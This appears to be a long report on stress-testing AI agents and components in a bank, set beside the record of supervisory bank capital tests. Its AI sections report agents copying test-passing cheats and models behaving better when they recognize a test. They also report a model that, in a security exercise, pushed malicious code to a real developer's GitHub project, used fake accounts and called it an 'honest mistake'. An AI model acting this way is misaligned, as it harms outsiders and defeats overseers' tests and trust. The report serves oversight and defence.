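| In a network, at least one cheating neighbor | 44% |

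Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was marked as accepted than when it was marked as rejected or had no label. Marking it as rejected did not stop the copying, probably because the cheat still showed the agents how to pass.

A colleague's warning in the team chat worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted the cheat. On a new problem with an empty file, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not seen one. This difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

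The network figures are weaker evidence than the rest. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256, and each agent saw the work of six neighbors. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 percent of agents to 30 percent within three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although that problem also had a planted cheater. Except for the planted cheater's own neighbors, whether an agent had a cheating neighbor depended on how cheating had already spread. The gap between 44 and 2 percent may therefore partly reflect other differences between agents with and without a cheating neighbor.

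Some agents also cheated without an example. In the first round of one team experiment, 33 percent cheated while the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. A bank could make the same mistake by telling its agents how it will measure their work.

These cheating rates should not carry over to a live service, because every task was a programming problem that no agent could honestly finish, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The choice of model also matters a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time, though its true cheating rate on such tasks could be as high as about 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude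 model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so a bank cannot choose a safe supplier from this result alone.

The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because many organizations keep shared records and use automated checks. Suppose our bank's agents clear sanctions alerts and share a case log. One agent closes an alert with a stock explanation that passes the automated check for completeness, and the log marks the case as resolved. The next agent to read the log can copy this shortcut. A test of a single agent with an empty log would miss this. The bank could instead plant such a case in a copy of the log, run a team of agents on old alerts, and count how many use the shortcut. If the bank finds a real case like this in its log, it should correct the label and probably delete the example as well, although Vaid did not test whether deletion works.

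### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker automatically pauses activity when some measure crosses a preset limit. A kill switch stops a component until someone decides to restart it. The CME's five-second pause was a circuit breaker, and it worked without anyone having to understand the crash first. According to IFM (2011), a training body for the futures industry, traders can enter orders during such a pause but the exchange does not execute them. This gave buyers time to return. Individual shares, which trade elsewhere, also had a crisis that afternoon. Within two weeks, US exchanges proposed five-minute pauses for shares in the S&P 500, according to the SEC.

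The case for automatic controls is strongest where agents act faster than people can respond. If a breaker stops our 10,000-action agent after one minute, it limits the damage to about 170 actions, compared with 2,500 while the duty manager decides. A short pause also does little harm if the alarm is false. Our bank could tolerate an unnecessary five-minute pause every week, so it can set the breaker's limit low. It could not use a kill switch as readily if restarting took three hours, most of the bank's four-hour tolerance.

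*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, proposes a switch in the payment system instead of the market-wide one that Breeden raised. If agents depend on card networks and payment systems, the authorities could stop them by withdrawing their access, even if the agent or its developer did not cooperate.

In February, some members of the AI Consortium raised the main objection to a kill switch, asking whether shutting off a faulty system might also impede payments across the financial system. The minutes do not name the speakers, and the views are not the Bank's. The objection applies especially to a switch inside a payment network, which must tell an agent's payments from everyone else's. According to Business Quarter, firms still need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with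 what authority. Until they can, a network-wide switch will either miss some agents or block payments made by people.

Within one bank, how strong the objection is depends on the fallback. Say the bank handles 30,000 payments an hour and uses a kill switch at noon because its screening model is giving wrong answers. If there is no fallback and every payment goes to the analysts, who can review 400 an hour, the service effectively stops. If the old rules engine takes over and holds 3 percent of payments, the analysts receive 900 an hour. They fall behind by 500 an hour, but more than 98 percent of payments get through without joining that backlog.

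The bank can also restrict a component without stopping it entirely. It could stop an agent from releasing doubtful payments while still letting it hold them, or cap how many it may release in an hour. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record that members recommended keeping agents' actions within clearly defined limits and setting up controls in advance.

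Those members also distinguished fast contagion, which might follow a provider's outage within minutes, from errors that spread slowly across firms and may show up only when someone compares the firms. Circuit breakers suit fast contagion but would do little against the shortcut in the case log, because closed alerts might rise by only a few percent a week. To catch that, the bank needs people to regularly reopen a random sample of closed cases.

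The bank should test restarting separately. After a two-hour stop, up to 60,000 payments could be waiting, and customers' agents may have sent many of them twice. If the bank releases them all at once, the surge could trip the breaker again. The bank should run the test on a copy of the system, with simulated customer agents that resend payments, and measure how quickly it can clear the queue without paying anyone twice.

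## AI components that behave differently under test

A bank can safely rehearse a restart with simulated customers, but the result applies to live payments only if its AI components behave the same way in both settings. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests for years while behaving quite differently on the road.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the official US emissions test, a car runs on laboratory rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software checked for signs of this test. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency listed the signs: steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. If they matched the test, the software kept the emissions controls fully on, and the car met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. In normal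 driving, the software turned the controls down, and emissions were up to 40 times the limit.

In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment or an impossible standard could not explain the Volkswagen results.

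More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the steering wheel would have stayed still in every one. The road measurements worked because the software could not detect them and the engineers could compare the exhaust with a known limit. Our bank can similarly draw a random sample of live payments after its screening model has scored them, when the model can no longer treat them differently. The bank's task is harder than the engineers', though, because an analyst must work out whether each decision was right.

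Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during emissions tests. An AI component could develop a similar difference without anyone planning it, for example if its training rewarded good behavior mainly in settings that look like tests. A model that sees only payment data can behave differently only if the test payments look different, perhaps because staff cleaned up the records first. An agent has more clues, because it also reads instructions, file names and replies from other systems, any of which might reveal a test.

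### How well models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Models estimated the probability that each came from a test. A model's score is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen test example a higher estimate than a randomly chosen example from real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

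Those models are now old, and the researchers had asked them to look for tests. A model may be able to recognize a test when asked, yet never mention the possibility while working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 simulated cybersecurity tasks that were really tests of whether it would stay within its limits (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model raised the possibility of such a test unprompted in only 2 percent of runs, but when asked afterward what the task was for, it identified it as one 45 percent of the time.

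Newer models seem to notice more often that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. Awareness of the test appeared to shape something the model did in 43 percent of test transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. An investigator examined each model's internal activity as well as its words, so the method can detect awareness that the model never mentions.

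Operators most need to know how awareness of the test changed the model's behavior, which the 43 percent figure doesn't measure. In a post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this change, or even of its direction. It does no harm if an agent notices a fake customer name and asks whether the data is real. But if noticing the name makes the agent start following its spending limit, the test can't show whether it would follow the limit in real use.

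### Acting on that recognition

Telling a model that it is being tested can show whether knowing this changes its behavior, separately from whether it would recognize the test on its own. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Some prompts began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs without the sentence and 53 percent with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent without it and 7 percent with it.

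Telling Fable 5.1 about the test made little difference. But a bank that rehearsed with Fable 5.2 in a plainly labeled test environment could see a cheating rate of 7 percent and then get closer to 34 percent in live work. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The sentence announcing the test may also have worked partly as a hint that good behavior was expected. Either way, the labeled test would be a poor guide to unlabeled work.

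Across a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited grading flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. It may have learned to avoid obvious traps without becoming equally reliable elsewhere, so an operator should include tasks in its tests where the shortcut is accidental rather than deliberately planted.

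### The AISI incident of July 2026

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, AISI measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks, using a common type of exercise in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and that the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

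On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of them. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

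In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted a malicious change to a GitHub project owned by a real developer with no connection to the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for approval. When someone else warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The developer never approved it, and the run ended when the model reached its text limit.

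AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", and AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled it. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions for some of the exercises mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with this mistake, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited network anyway. An operator could easily make the same mistake by giving its own agent a target that it cannot meet within its permissions.

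### What the replays varied

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas". To find out whether better information would have stopped the model, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run in a simulator with no internet connection. In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the developer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

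With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Our bank could quiz its payment agent about the rules, get correct answers, and still learn little about what the agent would do halfway through a long task.

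The researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 pieces of information, and Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit ban worked much better than the facts alone, but a bank would want a ban on sending payments to hold every time, and the true rate of continuing could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, frequently continued the attack even though they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

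Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the developer as simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would let the model continue its task. The researchers interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, but they could not establish its cause without details of the model's training.

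Anthropic examined a similar incident of its own and found that its monitoring system would probably have missed it, because the model's faulty reasoning made the actions look acceptable. An operator that relies on an agent's explanations could miss such an incident for the same reason. Checking the agent's actions against an independent record, such as the payment system's log, would be safer.

### Whether newer models have improved

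AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to measure how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When models did not try, their written reasoning gave some indication of why.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
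| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the Opus 5.5 result is more reassuring for an operator. GPT-5.5 didn't attack mostly because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack where doing so was easier. The 8 percent for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it reached its text limit.

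Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized a test. The possibility of a test came up far more often in their output than in Mythos 5's. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

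For GPT-6 Astra, the bias may be in the opposite direction. In 89 percent of its runs, it correctly stated that its tools' replies were fabricated. It might be more careful on the real internet, in which case the 32 percent is too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence when a model states that it is in a simulation, because models also say so when it is false. OpenAI found signs of such reasoning in 0.76 percent of its own staff's real use. If our bank's agent releases doubtful payments in a rehearsal and explains that the money is not real, the bank should count the test as a failure.

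### What 50 passed tests prove

Suppose that 5 percent of the components a bank might install have an ordinary fault that each test has a 10 percent chance of catching. Another 1 percent behave well only under test, and the remaining 94 percent are sound. A component with the ordinary fault has about a 0.5 percent chance (0.9^50) of passing 50 independent tests, while one that behaves well only under test passes them all.

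Out of 100,000 components, 5,000 have the ordinary fault, and about 26 of those pass all 50 tests. The 1,000 that behave well only under test all pass, as do the 94,000 sound ones. So a component that has passed all 50 tests has about a 0.03 percent chance of having the ordinary fault and about a 1.05 percent chance of behaving well only under test.

| Tests passed | Chance of an ordinary fault | Chance that it behaves well only under test |
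|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.03% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 1.05% |
| 50 | 0.03% | 1.05% |

The tests were well worth running, since they cut the total chance of a bad component from 6 percent to about 1.1 percent. But nearly all of the remaining risk comes from components that these tests cannot expose, and another 50 passes would barely reduce it. The chance of hidden misbehavior rises slightly after testing, because the tests remove other bad components but not these.

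Real components may recognize only some tests. If a component recognizes four tests in five and misbehaves in one in ten of the rest, each test has a 2 percent chance of catching it. Passing 50 tests then reduces the chance of hidden misbehavior from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent. This works only if recognition varies from one test to the next. If the component responds to something in the test environment, as Volkswagen's software did to the motionless steering wheel, it will recognize all 50. The bank would learn more from changing the environment, or from testing without notice, than from repeating the same test.

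### How likely hidden misbehavior is

The 1 percent in this calculation is an assumption, and a skeptic can fairly reply that there are few documented cases of hidden misbehavior in deployed services. If one component in 100,000 behaves well only under test, the chance that the bank's component does so is about 0.001 percent after 50 passes, far below the remaining 0.03 percent chance of an ordinary fault. The bank would then do better to spend its money on finding ordinary faults.

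Some evidence supports the skeptic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million internal transcripts after several Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

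However, neither result covers customers' live services. Anthropic's search looked first for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that quietly skipped approvals inside a company's own network. A model that recognized the sabotage tests as tests might also have behaved better than usual. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

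The short public record is some evidence that hidden misbehavior is uncommon, but an operator can't estimate the rate from it. Even Starling's sanctions fault went unnoticed for years, and a component that hid its errors would be harder to catch. The risk also differs between components. A bank can reasonably treat hidden misbehavior as a remote possibility in a model that only scores payments, but the AISI incident is reason enough to prepare for it in an agent that works for hours with access to other systems.

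### Testing limits and removal

The bank can test what an agent is able to do without relying on the agent to behave the same under test as in live use. Suppose the payment system should let the agent's account release no more than 200 doubtful payments an hour. In a copy of the system, staff can use that account to try to release 201 within an hour and check that the system refuses the last one. They can also try something the agent should never be able to do, such as editing the sanctions list. The results hold however the agent behaves, provided the live system has the same settings and the agent cannot change them.

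A working limit also caps the damage. If the bank takes 24 hours to discover that the agent is releasing payments it should hold, the agent can have wrongly released at most 4,800. With no limit and 30,000 payments an hour passing through, it could have wrongly released up to 720,000. Instructing the agent to release no more than 200 an hour would not guarantee this cap, since Mythos 5 sometimes ignored even an explicit ban.

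The limits must also protect outsiders during the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Closing off the environment makes it look less like real use. This weakens any test of how an agent chooses to behave, but has little effect on a test of whether the payment system refuses release number 201.

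The bank can also test whether payments continue without the agent. It should remove the agent at a busy hour, along with its accounts and any jobs it has scheduled, and measure whether the service stays within the four-hour tolerance. The fallback must not depend on the agent's own work. If a coding agent has been maintaining the old rules engine, for example, switching the agent off leaves its changes in place. The bank should restore the engine from a version the agent could not alter and check it against payments it already knows how to treat correctly. If the service passes, managers can switch the agent off as soon as they become suspicious, without first proving that it misbehaved.

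## How well supervisory stress tests of banks have predicted failure

Regulators have years of bank capital tests to compare with later failures, a record that nobody has for AI stress tests. Capital tests estimate whether a bank could absorb its losses in a bad economy, but some banks needed rescue within months of passing.

| Test | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, every quarter from 2002 to 2008 | Both reported enough capital in all 24 quarters | Government takeover in September 2008, costing $187.5 billion |
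| 19 US banks, May 2009 | 9 had enough capital, and 10 had to raise about $75 billion | All but one of the 10 met the target without new government money |
| 91 European banks, July 2010 | 84 passed, and 7 were short by €3.5 billion in total | Ireland needed a rescue in November, largely because of its banks |
| 90 European banks, July 2011 | 82 passed, and 8 were short by €2.5 billion in total | Dexia, which had passed, needed a rescue in October |
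| Large US banks, June 2022 | All passed, but the test did not cover Silicon Valley Bank | Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 |

A capital test forecasts how much a bank will lose if the economy follows a given path. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, divide any stress test into the exposures under stress, the scenario, the model that turns the scenario into losses, and the measure of the outcome. A fault in any of these can produce a false pass. If house prices fall 18 percent after a test that assumed 11 percent, the scenario was too mild, but the model may still have been right about the losses an 11 percent fall would cause.

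The share of correct results is a poor score for such forecasts, because most banks survive in any given year. If 3 of 100 banks will need rescue within a year, a test that passes all 100 is right about 97 of them but gives no warning about the other three. A better score counts how many of those three the test flagged and how many sound banks it also flagged.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had spent almost a decade developing a test of whether they could survive ten years of falling house prices and extreme interest rates. When the test took effect in 2002, prominent economists put the risk of insolvency at "effectively zero" for a company that met its standard.

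Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. A loan for more than 90 percent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60 percent in data from before 2000, and 16 times as likely in data from 2001 to 2008.

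At the end of 2007, the old model predicted that about 0.5 percent of the mortgages would default within two years, but about 2 percent did. Frame and colleagues fed the model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so a mild scenario cannot explain this error.

The scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would fall 11 percent from peak to trough, but they fell 18 percent. It also assumed that prices would rise slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans are most likely to default. Frame and colleagues calculated when different versions of the test would first have shown losses above the legal minimum capital of 45 cents for every $100 of guaranteed loans.

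| Version of the test | When losses first exceed the minimum |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model and scenario | Third quarter of 2008 |
| The model re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with credit scores, unemployment and other variables added | Second quarter of 2007 |
| The same improved model, with the fall in house prices that actually occurred | Third quarter of 2006 |

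OFHEO's own version would have produced a warning in the quarter when the government took over the companies. Re-estimating the model using only data available at the time would have produced the warning three quarters earlier. The last row reflects less badly on OFHEO, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall, and the researchers chose the extra variables with hindsight.

Even the improved test was seriously flawed because it counted only the mortgages already on the companies' books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Frame and colleagues point out that the test implied the companies could have survived with no capital at all if the same housing bust had come two years earlier, which they find implausible. Officials had considered including future loans but decided that any assumption about them would be too speculative.

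OFHEO's reasons for not updating the model are less clear than the model's errors. By law, the test had to be specific enough for anyone with the data to reproduce it, and OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Any important change then required public notice, a comment period, review by other agencies and republication. OFHEO also depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Frame and colleagues infer that these pressures discouraged updates.

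### The 2009 test of 19 US banks

In February 2009, with the financial crisis at its worst, the US Treasury announced a test of the 19 largest banking companies. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published each company's results on 7 May. It projected that the 19 would lose about $600 billion over two years in the harsher of two scenarios. Ten needed more capital, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever they could not raise from investors.

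The forecast of losses is hard to check because the harsh scenario only partly came true. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9 percent in 2009 and 10.3 percent in 2010, and the actual averages were 9.3 and 9.6 percent. House prices fell far less in 2009 than the 22 percent in the scenario. The test also led ten banks to raise capital, so their survival cannot show that the forecast was accurate.

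The evidence that the test restored confidence is better. Frame and colleagues note that observers widely considered it credible and believed it had reduced uncertainty about the banks. Investors could compare the published losses with their own estimates. More than half of the banks fell short, so the test did not look like an attempt to declare every bank healthy. The Treasury's promise meant that a bad result would lead to new capital rather than a run on the bank. The government was also lending to banks and guaranteeing their debts at the time, so the test was only part of the reason confidence returned.

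### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks on 23 July 2010. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue program, with up to €35 billion of it for the banks. In March 2011, Ireland's central bank ran a tougher test and found that the two banks needed €18.5 billion more capital, over five times the combined shortfall that the European test had found at all 91 banks. A stricter standard and eight months of worsening economic conditions account for some of that gap, but cannot easily explain all of it.

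The next European test, published on 15 July 2011, projected that the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia would have core capital worth 10.4 percent of its risk-weighted assets after the adverse scenario, well above the pass mark of 5 percent. Dexia relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and its lenders withdrew as they grew worried about its holdings of government bonds. In October, Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

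Dexia's result might have been a fair estimate of its capital after a recession, but in October the bank lacked cash, which the test did not measure.

The published data were more useful than the verdicts. The 2011 results included details of each bank's government bond holdings, so investors could work out the effect of a default, which the official scenario had left out. Borio and colleagues report that markets welcomed this information. But Europe had no common fund comparable to the US Treasury's promise, so a harsh result could have exposed a bank's weakness without providing a remedy.

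### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5 percent by February 2023. By the end of 2022, the bank had about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

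The bank had grown so fast that it did not have to take the Federal Reserve's test until 2024. An earlier test would probably not have exposed its vulnerability to rising interest rates. The severe scenarios published in February 2022 and February 2023 both described a deep recession in which rates fell or stayed very low, and falling rates would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. Making either recession deeper would not have exposed the problem, because rates still would not have risen.

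Silicon Valley Bank's own models showed that it was breaching its limits on interest-rate risk, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of the bank. In 2022 the bank changed its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, with little evidence for the change, and the measured risk fell. A test can fail as a forecast because someone adjusts it after an unwelcome result.

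### Why capital tests give little warning in calm times

Borio and colleagues studied macro stress tests, which cover a whole banking system or a large part of it. They knew of none that had detected the weaknesses building up before the 2008 crisis. The International Monetary Fund reported on 19 August 2008 that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed less than two months later.

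Borio and colleagues argue that this record reflects how the tests were designed, not bad luck. In their data on 43 crises in 30 countries, the banking crisis generally began before output fell sharply, whereas tests usually assume that a severe recession causes the crisis. An ordinary shock can break a fragile system when one firm's forced sales lower prices and cause losses at other firms. Most of the models left out this feedback. They also used relationships estimated mainly in calm years, so even a large shock produced modest losses.

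The data are misleading too, because a banking system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable, which Borio and colleagues call the "paradox of financial instability". During a credit boom, few borrowers default, profits are high and rising asset prices make debts look small. A test based on those figures therefore starts banks off with a large cushion against losses.

People would also have had trouble believing a realistic scenario. The gap between two closely related interest rates, one of them the rate at which banks lend to each other, was usually 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points before the crisis but rose above 3 points during it. A risk manager who proposed a gap that large in 2006 could not have cited a precedent.

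In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann (2009) ran simple tests on a large sample of past banking crises. Unless the economy was already weak, the vast majority of scenarios based on historical data were less severe than what followed. However, they note that the IMF had pointed out potential shortcomings of its models.

The Swiss bank UBS held securities backed by American mortgages and had bought partial protection against losses on them. Its internal models treated the protected holdings as having no risk, so no scenario could have shown a loss on them. Borio and colleagues conclude that UBS could have run the actual crisis through its models and found no problem.

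This record probably makes capital tests look worse than they are. When a bank raises capital after a poor result and then survives a recession, the record shows no failure that the test could have predicted. Still, the Irish banks, Dexia and Silicon Valley Bank show that the problem was not limited to the models of 2008, and a pass in good times is not strong evidence of safety.

Borio and colleagues defend other uses of the tests. Once a crisis has begun, everyone can see which assets are in trouble and people take harsh scenarios seriously, so a test can help to decide which banks need capital and how much. This requires public money to back the result and officials willing to find bad news. In calm times, a test makes economists, risk managers and supervisors use the same data and explain their disagreements. A supervisor who adds up banks' separate answers may find that they all expect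 to gain market share in a recession, which is impossible.

They also recommend harsher scenarios when credit and property prices are unusually high compared with past trends. A supervisor can also make the scenario more severe until the modeled system fails. If that takes an absurdly large shock, the supervisor should suspect the model before concluding that the system is safe.

### Published and secret models

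OFHEO's published model was hard to change. Publication also lets a bank choose investments whose risks the model underestimates. Suppose a regulator's model projects recession losses of 10 percent on office loans and 5 percent on hotel loans. The office figure is right, but hotel loans would lose 12 percent. A bank that knows this can move $10 billion from office loans to hotel loans, which lowers its projected losses by $500 million but raises its true losses in a recession by $200 million.

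Leitner and Williams analyze this choice mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their theory, banks game the test if the regulator reveals its model. If the model is secret, a bank that doesn't know how it treats loans to hotels may refuse good ones for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce this fear by making the test easier, and in some conditions it does best to reveal part of the model. Neither secrecy nor publication is always better in the theory.

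A bank may be able to predict its stress test result without seeing the Federal Reserve's model. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated among banks that took both. Some correlation is natural because a bank's loans change slowly, but a test that ranks banks almost exactly as it did the year before adds little information. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested more varied scenarios.

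Secrecy is also hard to defend when the test result determines how much capital a company must hold, because the company cannot check the calculation for mistakes. In a 2019 notice, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that some commenters wanted more detail about its models, while others warned that too much detail would let banks reverse-engineer the test.

The Federal Reserve moved towards publication in December 2024, when it announced in *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024) that it would seek comment on major changes. Banking groups sued that month for more information and a greater say. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing its scenarios and model documentation every year and inviting comment on any material change to the models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank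 stress tests* (2025).

A board member who supported the proposal argued in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that openness would build confidence in the test's fairness and that outside comments would improve the models. Barr (2025), the dissenter, predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the proposal would lead to gaming, less conservative models and an "ossified exercise" that would offer "illusory comfort".

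The board adopted the changes on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028, a bank's capital requirement will depend on the average of its last two results, according to a Chinese news report by Bao, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Federal Reserve expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

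Averaging two years' results can halve the swings. Each year one old result drops out and one new result comes in, both with half weight, so the average moves by half the difference between them. But the average is also slower to reflect a bad result. If a bank's result had called for a capital buffer of 3 percent for several years, then jumped to 7 percent and stayed there, the average would be 5 percent in the first year and reach 7 percent only in the second.

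It is too early to tell who is right about publication. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the tested banks' combined capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any other since a 2020 reform. This is not strong evidence of the weakening Barr had predicted, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had left the models largely unchanged from the year before. It had also frozen banks' capital requirements until 2027, so they had little to gain from gaming the test.

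The OFHEO case gives some support to Barr's warning about rigidity. The Federal Reserve is a much stronger agency and does not depend on Congress for its budget, but it too will now have to ask for public comment before making a material change. Barr would prefer to raise minimum capital requirements and make the test non-binding, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. Supervisors could then look for new weaknesses each year without changing a bank's capital requirement every time they improved a model.

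### Which lessons apply to AI components

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's stress test became outdated because its model stayed the same while the mortgages changed. Our bank could make the same mistake by testing its screening model on the same archive of old alerts every year. The bank should record the date of the newest case in the archive and add recent cases before each test.

The bank must also keep its list of components up to date, or its tests will miss new ones, much as OFHEO chose to ignore new loans. The number of AI systems at surveyed UK firms more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. If our bank's number doubled at a steady rate over two years and it retired none, a test that covered every system a year ago would omit about 29 percent of those now running.

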